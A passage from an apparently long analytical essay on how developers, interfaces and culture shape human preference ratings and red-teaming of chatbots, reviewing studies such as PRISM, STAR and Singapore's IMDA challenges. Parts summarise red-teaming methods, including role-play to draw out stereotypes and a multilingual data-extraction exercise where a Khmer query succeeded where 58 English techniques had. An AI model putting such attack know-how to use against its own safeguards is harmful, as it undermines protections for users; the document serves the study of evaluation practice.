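### What can a developer do about it?

The easiest remedy is to weight the votes. In the example, group X makes up 80% of the pool but half the users, so each X vote should count 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times and each Y vote 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted share for A is then 40%, as it should be. Weighting makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few Y raters. With 1,000 raters, the weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted vote among 640.

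Weights can't represent people who are missing from the sample. PRISM and D3CODE recruited only people who could take part in English, and someone in Cairo who reads English comfortably may not think like her neighbours. Weights also correct only for traits the developer records. A census gives the share of people in each age group, but not the share who care strongly about protecting others from harm, the trait that mattered in D3CODE.

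Collecting more ratings from under-represented groups is better but expensive. Saakyan and colleagues trained a language model to identify comments that people from different cultures were likely to disagree about, with moderate success. A developer could send those comments to a wider pool of raters and use fewer raters for uncontroversial ones.

Another approach is to give the groups their own scores. Petrova and colleagues added terms for age, ethnicity and politics to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, the score of model A for a particular rater is

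score of A = shared score + age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + political adjustment

They estimated all the terms together, so that data from the whole sample made the estimates for small groups more stable, and then weighted the adjustments by census figures. Because the formula only adds the adjustments together, it can't capture the effect if young Conservatives like a model for reasons that don't apply to other young people or other Conservatives.

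Other researchers model individual raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives (2025)* compares several such systems, including Jury Learning, which predicts each rater's verdict from the text, her identity and her group. A developer can then choose which raters make up the simulated jury. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation (2025)* proposes describing a rater by values inferred from her past ratings instead of by her demographics. This fits the finding that a person's own ratings predict her judgments better than her group does, but it requires some ratings from everyone the system is supposed to represent.

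A developer that knows what each group prefers still has to decide what the chatbot should say. In the example, giving everyone answer B would match people's preferences 60% of the time. Giving A to group X and B to group Y would raise that to 70%, but the chatbot would have to know or guess who was asking.

With three or more options, there may be no clear winner. If a third of people rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same score, which would hide the disagreement. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries (2026)* applies a method from voting theory to this problem, using votes from HUMAINE and other sources. The method, called a maximal lottery, picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no rival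 can beat the pick by majority vote on average. In the example above, each model would have a one-third chance of being picked.

All of these remedies treat the recorded choices as people's real preferences. Suppose people in group Y really prefer A 30% of the time but choose it only 20% of the time when a foreign company is asking. This lowers the vote for A from 54% to 52% in the pool that is 80% X, and from 45% to 40% after the developer weights the groups equally. A separate score for group Y would be off by ten percentage points.

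## Can a developer influence raters it never meets?

Most raters work alone at a screen, never speak to anyone from the company that will use their answers, and often don't know which company it is. This is a serious objection to comparing raters with survey respondents, because interviewer effects usually shrink when people fill in a form themselves.

An early meta-analysis by De Leeuw, Hox and Van der Zouwen covered 28 articles comparing postal surveys with face-to-face interviews and 19 comparing them with telephone interviews. More people agreed to the interviews, and they skipped fewer questions, but postal surveys got more accurate answers and generally did better on sensitive subjects. Computers have a similar advantage over interviewers. In one comparison, 33% of women told a computer that they had had anal sex, while 24% told an interviewer. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001),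 in *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, note that asking highly sensitive questions by computer seems to reduce or remove socially desirable answers, even when the computer reads the questions aloud.

Most of this evidence is about embarrassment, though, and preferring one recipe to another isn't embarrassing. A rater may worry more about whether the client will accept her work, and she would still have that worry without an interviewer present.

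Online participants also seem fairly resistant to hints about what a researcher wants. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. Telling them didn't change the results. But those people were answering a single survey, and a rater who has spent months on a project with regular feedback has had far more chance to learn what the client likes.

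A self-administered survey can also include something like an interviewer. Animated figures asked the questions in a web survey of 1,735 Americans, half of them Black and half white. More people reported strong opposition to preferences in hiring when the figure was white than when it was Black, although it was visibly not human. Raters usually see only text, so they have much less to react to.

### Do raters care who the client is?

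In *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, Leeper and Thorson (2019) varied whether an online survey's sponsor was a university or a marketing firm. They found no effect on the quality of the answers, including people's tendency to give socially desirable ones.

Other researchers have posted the same survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, under invented names such as Ebony Gaines and Brett Walsh. Each worker could see only one of eight names, in the advertisement and on the consent form. The researcher's apparent race made no significant difference to answers about race, and there was little sign that it changed who took part. Answers about women were 2 to 4 percentage points more favourable under women's names, but that could have been chance. The experiment had about 2,000 respondents, enough to make an effect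 of more than five points unlikely. However, many may not have noticed the name, which is a weaker cue than a voice or a face.

An employer's identity can affect how hard people work online. In *Do workers discriminate against their out-group Employers?*, Asad, Banerjee and Bhattacharya (2021) recruited 6,000 white Americans on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each of them an employer they could see was Black or white. The workers showed more concern for the Black employers' welfare, but a small gift raised their effort more when the employer was white. Asad and colleagues measured effort, so the experiment can't show whether workers would also have changed their opinions to suit an employer.

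Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues (2023) varied the nationality of a funder. In 2013, they asked 1,152 young Pakistani men to fill in a personality questionnaire, then offered them a bonus they could accept only by ticking a box thanking the funder. For some men the funder was the American government, and for others it was a university in Lahore. The offer came after the questionnaire, so it couldn't have influenced the answers. Corstange (2014) reported a field experiment on foreign survey sponsors in Lebanon.

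Nobody seems to have run an experiment that randomly varies the apparent nationality, or other background, of the client for whom people rate AI answers. The null results from online surveys are a reason to expect a small effect, but none of those surveys combined a foreign client with regular work that the client could refuse to pay for.

### Guidelines, examples and rejected work

A client can tell raters what to do without ever meeting them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for AI developers, found that briefings, written guidelines and quality checks all served clients' demands and left workers little room for their own interpretation. In *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), full-time employees of labelling companies rarely questioned the power that managers and clients had over how workers understood the data.

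When guidelines are unclear, workers have to fill the gaps. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), they often assume that the client knows more than they do, since the client supplied the data and the labels. They try to judge as the client would, often without knowing much about what the labels are for. This is different from politeness. A rater in Nairobi who imagines what a Californian would find rude may think that this is her job, and she would do it just as readily on paper, alone and anonymously. So the evidence from self-administered surveys offers little reassurance here.

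But these findings come from fieldwork and interviews, mostly about labelling data rather than choosing between chatbot answers. They make it plausible that raters defer to clients, but don't show how many answers change as a result. Harvey and colleagues point out that many papers don't describe how people labelled the data at all, so outsiders usually can't check the guidelines.

Some published instructions look fairly neutral. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in models that predict preferences, told raters only that "a group of researchers" wanted to improve the evaluation of AI text. The instructions asked for detailed reasons and warned that the researchers could not accept careless work, but they did not favour either answer. Still, raters who must explain their choice in writing might prefer the answer whose merits are easier to describe.

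Examples of correct labels could influence raters more than general instructions do, because they show what the client would choose. No study seems to have isolated their effect on which AI answers raters prefer. Their influence would depend largely on who wrote the labels. If the developer's staff in California wrote them, raters who study them learn Californian judgements, and a test based on them will screen out people who judge differently. A project can partly avoid this by testing raters only on items on which nearly all earlier raters agreed.

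Clients can also refuse to pay. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites a survey in which 94% of online workers had had work rejected or had gone unpaid. The figure counts workers, not tasks, so it includes people to whom this happened only once. Even so, nearly all of them knew it could happen, and *CrowdWorkSheets* adds that unclear instructions often cause the rejections. No experiment seems to have changed only the threat of rejection and measured the effect on preferences. Promising raters that they can answer freely may not solve the problem. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, warn that common remedies for socially desirable answers can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

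### When the screen suggests an answer

There is much better evidence that the rating screen itself can change people's answers. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about COVID-19 and vaccines, and decided which of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts.

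One group had no help. The others saw labels chosen by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, shown as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

| Workers who had to agree | Share of GPT-4's labels chosen without suggestions | Share chosen with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
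| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions, so revealing that the labels came from AI made little difference at the usual threshold of three votes. Full agreement was highest, at 38%, when the form had already highlighted the labels.

Some of this may have been help rather than deference, since a list can remind people of labels they would have overlooked. The workers don't seem to have been clicking without thinking, because they took no less time than the unassisted group and failed the comprehension checks about as often. But the suggestions changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers. The number of excerpts labeled as describing people who based their decisions on data rose from 4 of 200 without suggestions to 19 with them.

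GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it using F1, which penalises both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when they treated the unassisted labels as correct, and 0.79 when they instead used the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues didn't vary anyone's cultural background. But if workers in Kenya and the United States both shifted their labels towards the same suggestions, the labels would become more alike and could hide a real difference between the two groups.

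### Preferences for answers nobody offers

Developers influence raters most directly by choosing which answers the raters compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, examined how much that choice leaves out. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked the best of four answers to each.

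The researchers had prepared three of the four answers in each set. One was balanced, and the other two expressed opposite values. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3, one of Meta's own models. Most of the sets used the World Values Survey's two scales, which run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. A person scored 1 for choosing a secular answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one, and their average gave their position on that scale. The other scale worked the same way. Most people came out near the middle, but every country had many people with each combination of values.

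Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. In English, almost all the models' answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. To see how many people these answers fitted, the researchers took the models' lowest score on each scale and found that only 41% of the people scored at least that high on both. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

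The other 59% may still have liked the models' answers, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone picked the ordinary Llama answer. Those were the times when people were happiest with what a chatbot normally writes. Each person's position also depended on few choices. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned these two scales, or seven for each if they were evenly divided, and someone who clicked at random seven times would often end up well away from the middle. Part of the variety among people is therefore noise, but noise can't explain why all 21 models leaned in the same direction.

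This matters for training because developers usually produce the answers for raters by sampling several times independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four replies shown to a religious rater are secular, she can only pick the one she minds least. Even if the evaluator comes from her own congregation and she is completely candid, the data won't contain her preference. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

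The Bradley-Terry model can't recover the missing preference because the comparisons only rank the four secular replies against each other. A religious reply's score depends on whatever the reward model has learned elsewhere. Adding more religious raters won't help. An experiment on cultural matching could have the same problem, since raters from different cultures may make similar choices only because the answers hardly differ.

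Zhang and colleagues tested this with requests from the PRISM dataset. They used GPT-4o instead of human raters to pick whichever answer was closer to a particular value, such as tradition, and then trained Llama models on its choices. Training on answers from ordinary sampling barely moved the Llama models towards that value, even when 21 different models had supplied the answers. GPT-4o made some mistakes, but it applied one fixed rule and had no client to please, so the failure came from the answers it had to choose from.

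As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four answers at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned with these sets beat their original versions on the chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time, up from close to half. Prompting one model this way worked much better than sampling 21 models independently.

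They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the rater's written explanation of her choice, where she could say that none of the answers was what she wanted.

Raters can still choose only among answers the model wrote. In the test, four in ten sets had no traditional answer, and the traditional answers a model does write may not appeal to traditional people. If believers reject a clumsy religious reply, a developer could wrongly conclude that they prefer secular ones. Asking people from each community to write some of the answers would be a useful check.

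### What if the rater has no preference?

A client's wishes probably influence people more when they have no firm view of their own. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers that looked random. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Rating tasks that require a choice can also lead people with no opinion to give an answer.

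In PRISM, a chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same person rated that reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That rater may have had a real view both times, first seeing the answer as balanced and later as evasive.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, and the classification is partly a matter of judgement.

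They also looked at PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such errors don't cancel out in a large dataset, as random errors mostly would, because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the least consistent raters could therefore flip the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues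 leave open whether removing the least consistent raters would improve a trained model.

These inconsistencies aren't evidence that raters were pleasing a developer, because the evaluator stayed the same. But they suggest that such influence would be easiest to find in choices like which of two greetings a rater prefers. A hint about what the company likes could easily decide that choice, but it probably won't change her mind about reactor sabotage.

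Working conditions might also affect preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend weeks on stressful or distressing material may start to reward different answers. The recorded preference would then be an average over the states the raters were in:

P(A preferred to B) = the sum, over all states, of (share of ratings made in that state) × (probability of choosing A in that state)

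If rested raters choose A 50% of the time, exhausted raters choose it 60% of the time, and each group supplies half the ratings, A is chosen 55% of the time overall. A few random bad days around a normal state would mostly average out, but exhaustion across a whole team would not.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a planned pilot audit but no results yet. Feedback datasets rarely record how long a rater has been working or what she had to read beforehand, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from choosing between chatbot answers. If the hypothesis is right, it complicates comparisons between countries. Raters in one country might differ from those in another because their contractor also gives them violent material to label.

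### How far could a steady pull shift the results?

Dell and colleagues found that the men in Bangalore who chose between two identical video clips favoured the interviewer's by about 2.5 to 1. Suppose raters favoured a developer's answer just as strongly. If two answers were equally good, raters would choose the developer's 2.5 / (2.5 + 1) = 71% of the time. If the bias multiplied the odds by 2.5 in every comparison, a developer's answer that only 30% of raters really preferred would still win narrowly, with 52%.

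Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, turn such percentages into points. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is A's lead in points

Two equal players have a D of 0 and each win half the time. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Odds of 2.5 to 1 correspond to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(2.5), or about 160 points, so a model no better than its rival would appear to be that far ahead.

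The real effect is likely to be much smaller, because the men in Bangalore knew which clip belonged to the interviewer, while raters usually don't know which model wrote which answer. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) kept this from raters by hiding the companies' names and calling the models "Model A" to "Model D". If the effect occurred in only one comparison in five, the developer's answer would win 54% of the time, a lead of about 30 rating points.

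Hiding names helps less in RLHF, where both answers often come from the same developer. Raters there would be drawn to whatever style they think the company wants, such as a more cautious tone, and they can recognise that style without a label. With the penalty weight τ at 0.1, if raters preferred the cautious answer 54% of the time, training would multiply its odds against the other answer by about 5.6.

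## Do red teamers from the affected group find and report different failures?

A rater judges answers that somebody else has chosen, while a red teamer usually decides what to look for, tries to make the model fail, and then judges whether it has failed. A Malay tester might think of a stereotype that few people in California have heard of. She might also be better at getting a model to repeat it, or might notice it in an answer that looks harmless to other people.

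A red teamer's background could matter for choosing what to test, making the model fail, or judging its responses, and the remedies differ. If it matters mainly for choosing what to test, a developer can ask people from each community for a list of topics and let anyone do the testing. If it matters mainly for judging, outsiders can do the testing and members of the group can review the transcripts. Members of the group need to spend hours trying to get the model to insult them only if their background matters for making it fail.

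### Choosing what to test

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, invited 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to test four language models for cultural bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), each country's experts first voted on the kinds of bias that worried them most.

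| Country | Top three concerns, in order |
|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
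| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age |

The nine categories the organisers offered did not include caste or physical appearance. Even a familiar category could involve a bias that was less familiar. The Vietnamese experts, for example, chose age because people in Vietnam tend to favour the old over the young.

IMDA didn't ask outsiders to draw up lists for the same countries, so it's hard to say how much they would have missed. An American who had read a little about India would surely have thought of caste, but would have been less likely to think of "wat kids" (temple kids), a Thai expression for poor children.

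No team put sexual orientation or disability in its top three, although the Indonesian experts described a perception in their country that links LGBT people with AIDS. A red teamer can share a nationality with a model's users without belonging to the group that a bias harms, as when a Brahmin professor from Chennai tests a model for prejudice against lower castes.

Many red teamers don't choose their own topics, because they reuse existing collections of prompts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who make or use such collections. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. One team collecting stigmas kept only those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. A tester in Jakarta who works through that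 collection will test for stigmas that Americans recognise, even if she knows Indonesia well.

The rules of an exercise also limit which failures testers report. In Singapore, testers earned three points for a biased answer to a single prompt, fewer if they needed two or three prompts, and nothing if they needed more. IMDA wanted short examples that it could turn into automated tests, and 86.1% of the accepted findings took only one prompt. Biases that emerge slowly over a long conversation would have been missing from the findings, wherever the testers came from.

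Translating an existing test into another language can still miss harms specific to that language's speakers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' refusals carried over surprisingly well, even though Microsoft had done the final stage of training only in English. But a model can refuse the same requests in Chinese as in English and still repeat a slur about people from Henan that no English test contains. Bullwinkel and colleagues call for tests that redefine harm for different political and cultural settings.

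### Making the model fail

The best comparison of insiders and outsiders at this step is Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), in which 225 red teamers, all living in the United States, held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. The conversations date from January 2024, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison between testers may be less dated.

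A program assembled each tester's instructions at random. The instructions specified which rule to make the model break, how aggressively to push and what kind of user to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also specified a target group, defined by race, gender or both (Black women, for example). Testers could choose only the topic of conversation. Members of the target group made half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders made the other half.

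| What counted as success | In-group testers | Out-group testers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| The model broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

Neither difference is significant, and they point in opposite directions, but this is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. Weidinger and colleagues don't give the number of conversations behind each percentage, but the p-values give a rough estimate of the uncertainty. A gap of 6 points with a p of 0.10 implies a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +13 points. For the assigned rule, it runs from about −9 to +3. A test this precise would detect a true gap four times out of five, the usual standard, only if the gap were at least eight to ten points.

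The design also gave testers from the targeted group little chance to use their inside knowledge. STAR specified which group to target, and most Americans already know the common stereotypes about Black women or Asian men. Inside knowledge might help more with a prejudice that outsiders rarely encounter.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied prejudice against students of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. South Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a word that implies their students are inferior. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities and gave them 45 minutes to draw out this prejudice from a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT.

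The participants drew heavily on their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the chatbot to play such a parent. Others pressed further when an answer gave them the same uneasy feeling as a real encounter. They also used general techniques from a sheet the researchers provided. The most common was role-play, which doesn't require any experience of discrimination.

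The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. One was sure that someone who hadn't experienced the stereotype couldn't ask such deep questions. That may be true, but the study had no outsiders for comparison, and the participants scored their own attempts. Graduates of Seoul's top universities have presumably heard many jokes about *jibangdae* too, and might have done just as well.

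### Judging the answer

A red teamer's background makes a clearer difference once the model has answered. In the Singapore exercise, one model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, giving the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A Singaporean tester flagged these as racial stereotypes. Someone who couldn't tell which name belonged to which ethnic group would have missed them, because the conversation otherwise just shows three remorseful men chatting in a canteen.

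Judges can also lack knowledge of local law or manners. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a researcher working abroad who couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. Another researcher pointed out that "that's a good question" is a normal reply in English but sounds odd in Korean.

STAR measured how much the rater's background matters. Two people normally rated each conversation, and both belonged to the targeted demographic group if there was one. Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from people outside the group. The table shows how often each kind of rater said the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

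| Rule | In-group raters | Out-group raters | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The combined figures are unreliable. In the paper's text, in-group raters marked 45% of conversations as violations and out-group raters marked 30%, but the table gives 39% for the out-group. Neither out-group figure fits the group's separate results, which are both 41% and should combine to about 41%. That would make the overall gap about four percentage points instead of fifteen.

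The difference between the nine-point gap for hate speech and the three-point gap for stereotypes could well be chance, so it doesn't show that background matters for one but not the other. The comparison also mixes different conversations, because only 17% of them had both kinds of rater. And the in-group included white people judging attacks on white people and men judging attacks on men, so the average could hide a larger gap for groups that face more prejudice.

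The instructions may also have contributed. Raters read that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it because of their lived experience, and that their own answers to a demographic survey made them suitable judges. This is a demand characteristic, because a woman who has just read that women are the best judges of harassment may feel that the researchers expect her to find some.

In Singapore, the judge's background changed along with the test language. Experts from each country worked first in English and then in a language of their own country. IMDA staff judged the English results, and one annotator from each country who was proficient in the language judged the rest.

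| Language | Judge | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | IMDA staff | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | One annotator per country | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Total | | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |

IMDA takes the higher rate as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker in regional languages, though it warns that other factors may have contributed. Local judges may also have recognised biases that Singaporean officials missed, or simply scored their compatriots more generously. To separate these explanations, both sets of judges would have to score the same conversations in translation. IMDA also points out that 69.4% of the accepted findings were in regional languages, but so were 62.5% of the submissions.

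These percentages measure how often a judge agreed with a tester who was competing for points, not how often the models failed, because testers submitted only the answers they considered biased.

The exercise provides some evidence of false alarms by people who knew the culture. In one submission, a model suggested cities in Bihar, an Indian state, for a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. The tester criticised the answer for ignoring other regions. IMDA thought the criticism might be unfair, since many Indians look for a partner from a similar background. Some testers forced a model to say which of two ethnic groups was more likely to commit a crime. The model may have picked whichever group came first, and IMDA suggests reversing the order to check.

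The 2026 exercise avoided disputes of this kind by testing for data leaks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. A tester succeeded by obtaining a hidden code, so nobody's cultural judgement affected the score. Language still seemed to matter. In one case, a tester needed about an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. Differences in judges' opinions can't explain that gap, although it is only one example. Because the exercise was scored this way, it can't measure whether an answer insults anyone.

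### Expertise or a lower threshold?

In-group raters in STAR may have marked more hate speech because they recognised violations that others missed, or because they saw the same things and objected more readily. Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise, which favours the first explanation, but a higher number of objections is consistent with both.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 conversations really break the rule, and that raters flag the same share as they did for hate speech in STAR. The totals below come from that study, and the other numbers are invented.

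| Raters | Violations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| In-group with more expertise | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| In-group with a lower threshold | 38 | 12 | 50 |

Psychologists separate the two using signal detection theory. They measure how well someone tells violations from harmless cases as

sensitivity = z(share of violations flagged) − z(share of harmless cases flagged)

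Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is 1.4 for both the out-group and the in-group with a lower threshold, and 2.0 for the in-group with more expertise.

The calculation requires someone to know which conversations really break the rule. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, do without that knowledge. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) uses one to separate how hateful a comment is from how severe the rater is. In simplified form,

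log odds that a rater flags a comment = hatefulness of the comment − the rater's threshold

*Rating the Raters* (2026) adjusts for the group a comment targets, so that a rater can have one threshold for comments about Muslims and another for comments about women. The study applied this adjustment to language models acting as raters, but researchers could also use it to test whether people judge comments about their own group more strictly.

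Such a model still can't show that the stricter rater is right. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) estimated a score for each of 857 people on comments about each of eight social groups. This score is usually called "ability", but the researchers assumed no correct answers, so a high score only meant that someone flagged more than other people did. A more elaborate model could also estimate how consistently each rater separates hateful comments from harmless ones. But it would learn which comments are hateful from the raters' combined verdicts, so if only two raters in fifty recognise an old slur, it would treat their objections as mistakes.

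Researchers could get better evidence by shuffling the names in the dialogue between the Singaporean prisoners, so that the gambler is Malay and the drug user Chinese. Raters who know the stereotypes should object to the original much more often than to the shuffled version, while raters who are simply quick to object to ethnic names in a prison should object to both.

Researchers could also explain an insider's objection to outsiders and ask them to judge again. Outsiders who change their minds had lacked knowledge, while those who understand the objection and still disagree have different standards from the insider. STAR came close to this test because raters had to give reasons, and a third person read them whenever the first two disagreed strongly. But the third person also usually belonged to the target group, so the procedure doesn't show whether insiders' reasons convince outsiders.

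*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) suggests another check. Raters from particular identity groups and a general control group judged the same comments, answering separate questions about identity attacks, insults and profanity. Recognising a swear word takes little inside knowledge, so if members of a group also report more profanity than the control group, a lower threshold for flagging comments probably explains at least part of their stricter ratings.

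The reasons that raters gave in STAR suggest that the two groups differed in both expertise and standards. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, which fits expertise. Out-group raters were more likely to excuse an answer because it contained a disclaimer. Everyone can see a disclaimer, so that looks like a difference in standards. But out-group raters were stricter when the model failed to object to a user's offensive statement, and in-group raters should have flagged those cases too if they had a lower threshold for everything. Weidinger and colleagues based these observations on a sample of the comments and present them only as hints.

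How much the distinction matters depends on the role the developer gives its raters. If they have authority in Coyne's sense, meaning that they represent the affected group and can decide what offends it, their threshold is right by definition. If they apply a company rule against promoting hatred, a rater who also flags a factual account of slavery is making an error, whatever her background. Weidinger and colleagues reasonably want both expertise and authority from in-group raters, but a higher rate of objections isn't evidence of expertise.

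### What do testers leave out of their reports?

None of these exercises varied who received the findings. All of STAR's participants worked for Google DeepMind's researchers, and all the teams in Singapore reported to the same organisers. The results therefore can't show whether an Indonesian tester would tell an Indonesian company about failures she wouldn't mention to a Singaporean agency.

The Chinese experts might have ranked the topics differently for a Chinese organiser. They put national identity first, and their examples concerned Western prejudices about Chinese people, such as that they have strange tastes in food. These prejudices may well have been their greatest worry. But people also tend to protect their group's image in front of outsiders, as respondents did in the African surveys, and it is easier to complain abroad about foreigners' prejudices than about prejudices between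 Chinese people.

Insiders may also hold back because they want to seem objective. Some of the Korean participants were hurt by answers that presented the inferiority of regional universities as a statistical fact. But many participants told themselves that their discomfort didn't prove harm, and forced themselves to rate such answers as safe. An expert who feared seeming oversensitive would do the same, and the developer would receive fewer reports from the people it had recruited to notice subtle harm.

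The researchers' backgrounds may have affected how participants spoke to them about stigma, but the study didn't test this. Most of the researchers came from KAIST, one of South Korea's most selective universities, and two came from Keimyung University, a regional university in Daegu.

### What it costs to test for prejudice against oneself

Kim, Lim and colleagues measured the participants' state of mind before and after the 45 minutes. The effect size d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 or more large.

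| Measure | Change | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | | 0.24 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | | 0.71 |

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and two felt their own future might not turn out well. Several, including one who said "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," took the chatbot's answers as evidence of what other Koreans secretly think.

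Succeeding at the task could upset participants more than failing. Making the chatbot insult people like them meant they had done the job well, and several described feeling both proud and hurt. Some were relieved when the chatbot refused. But one man whose attempts all failed felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make it call him inferior.

It isn't clear how much of the distress came from belonging to the group. The study had no comparison group of outsiders reading the same insults, and anyone might feel worse after 45 minutes of them. It also had no follow-up, so the effects may have passed within an hour or lasted for weeks. The researchers had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, which probably made the average reaction milder than it would be among unscreened testers. But they had also asked for people who had already felt hurt by the stereotype.

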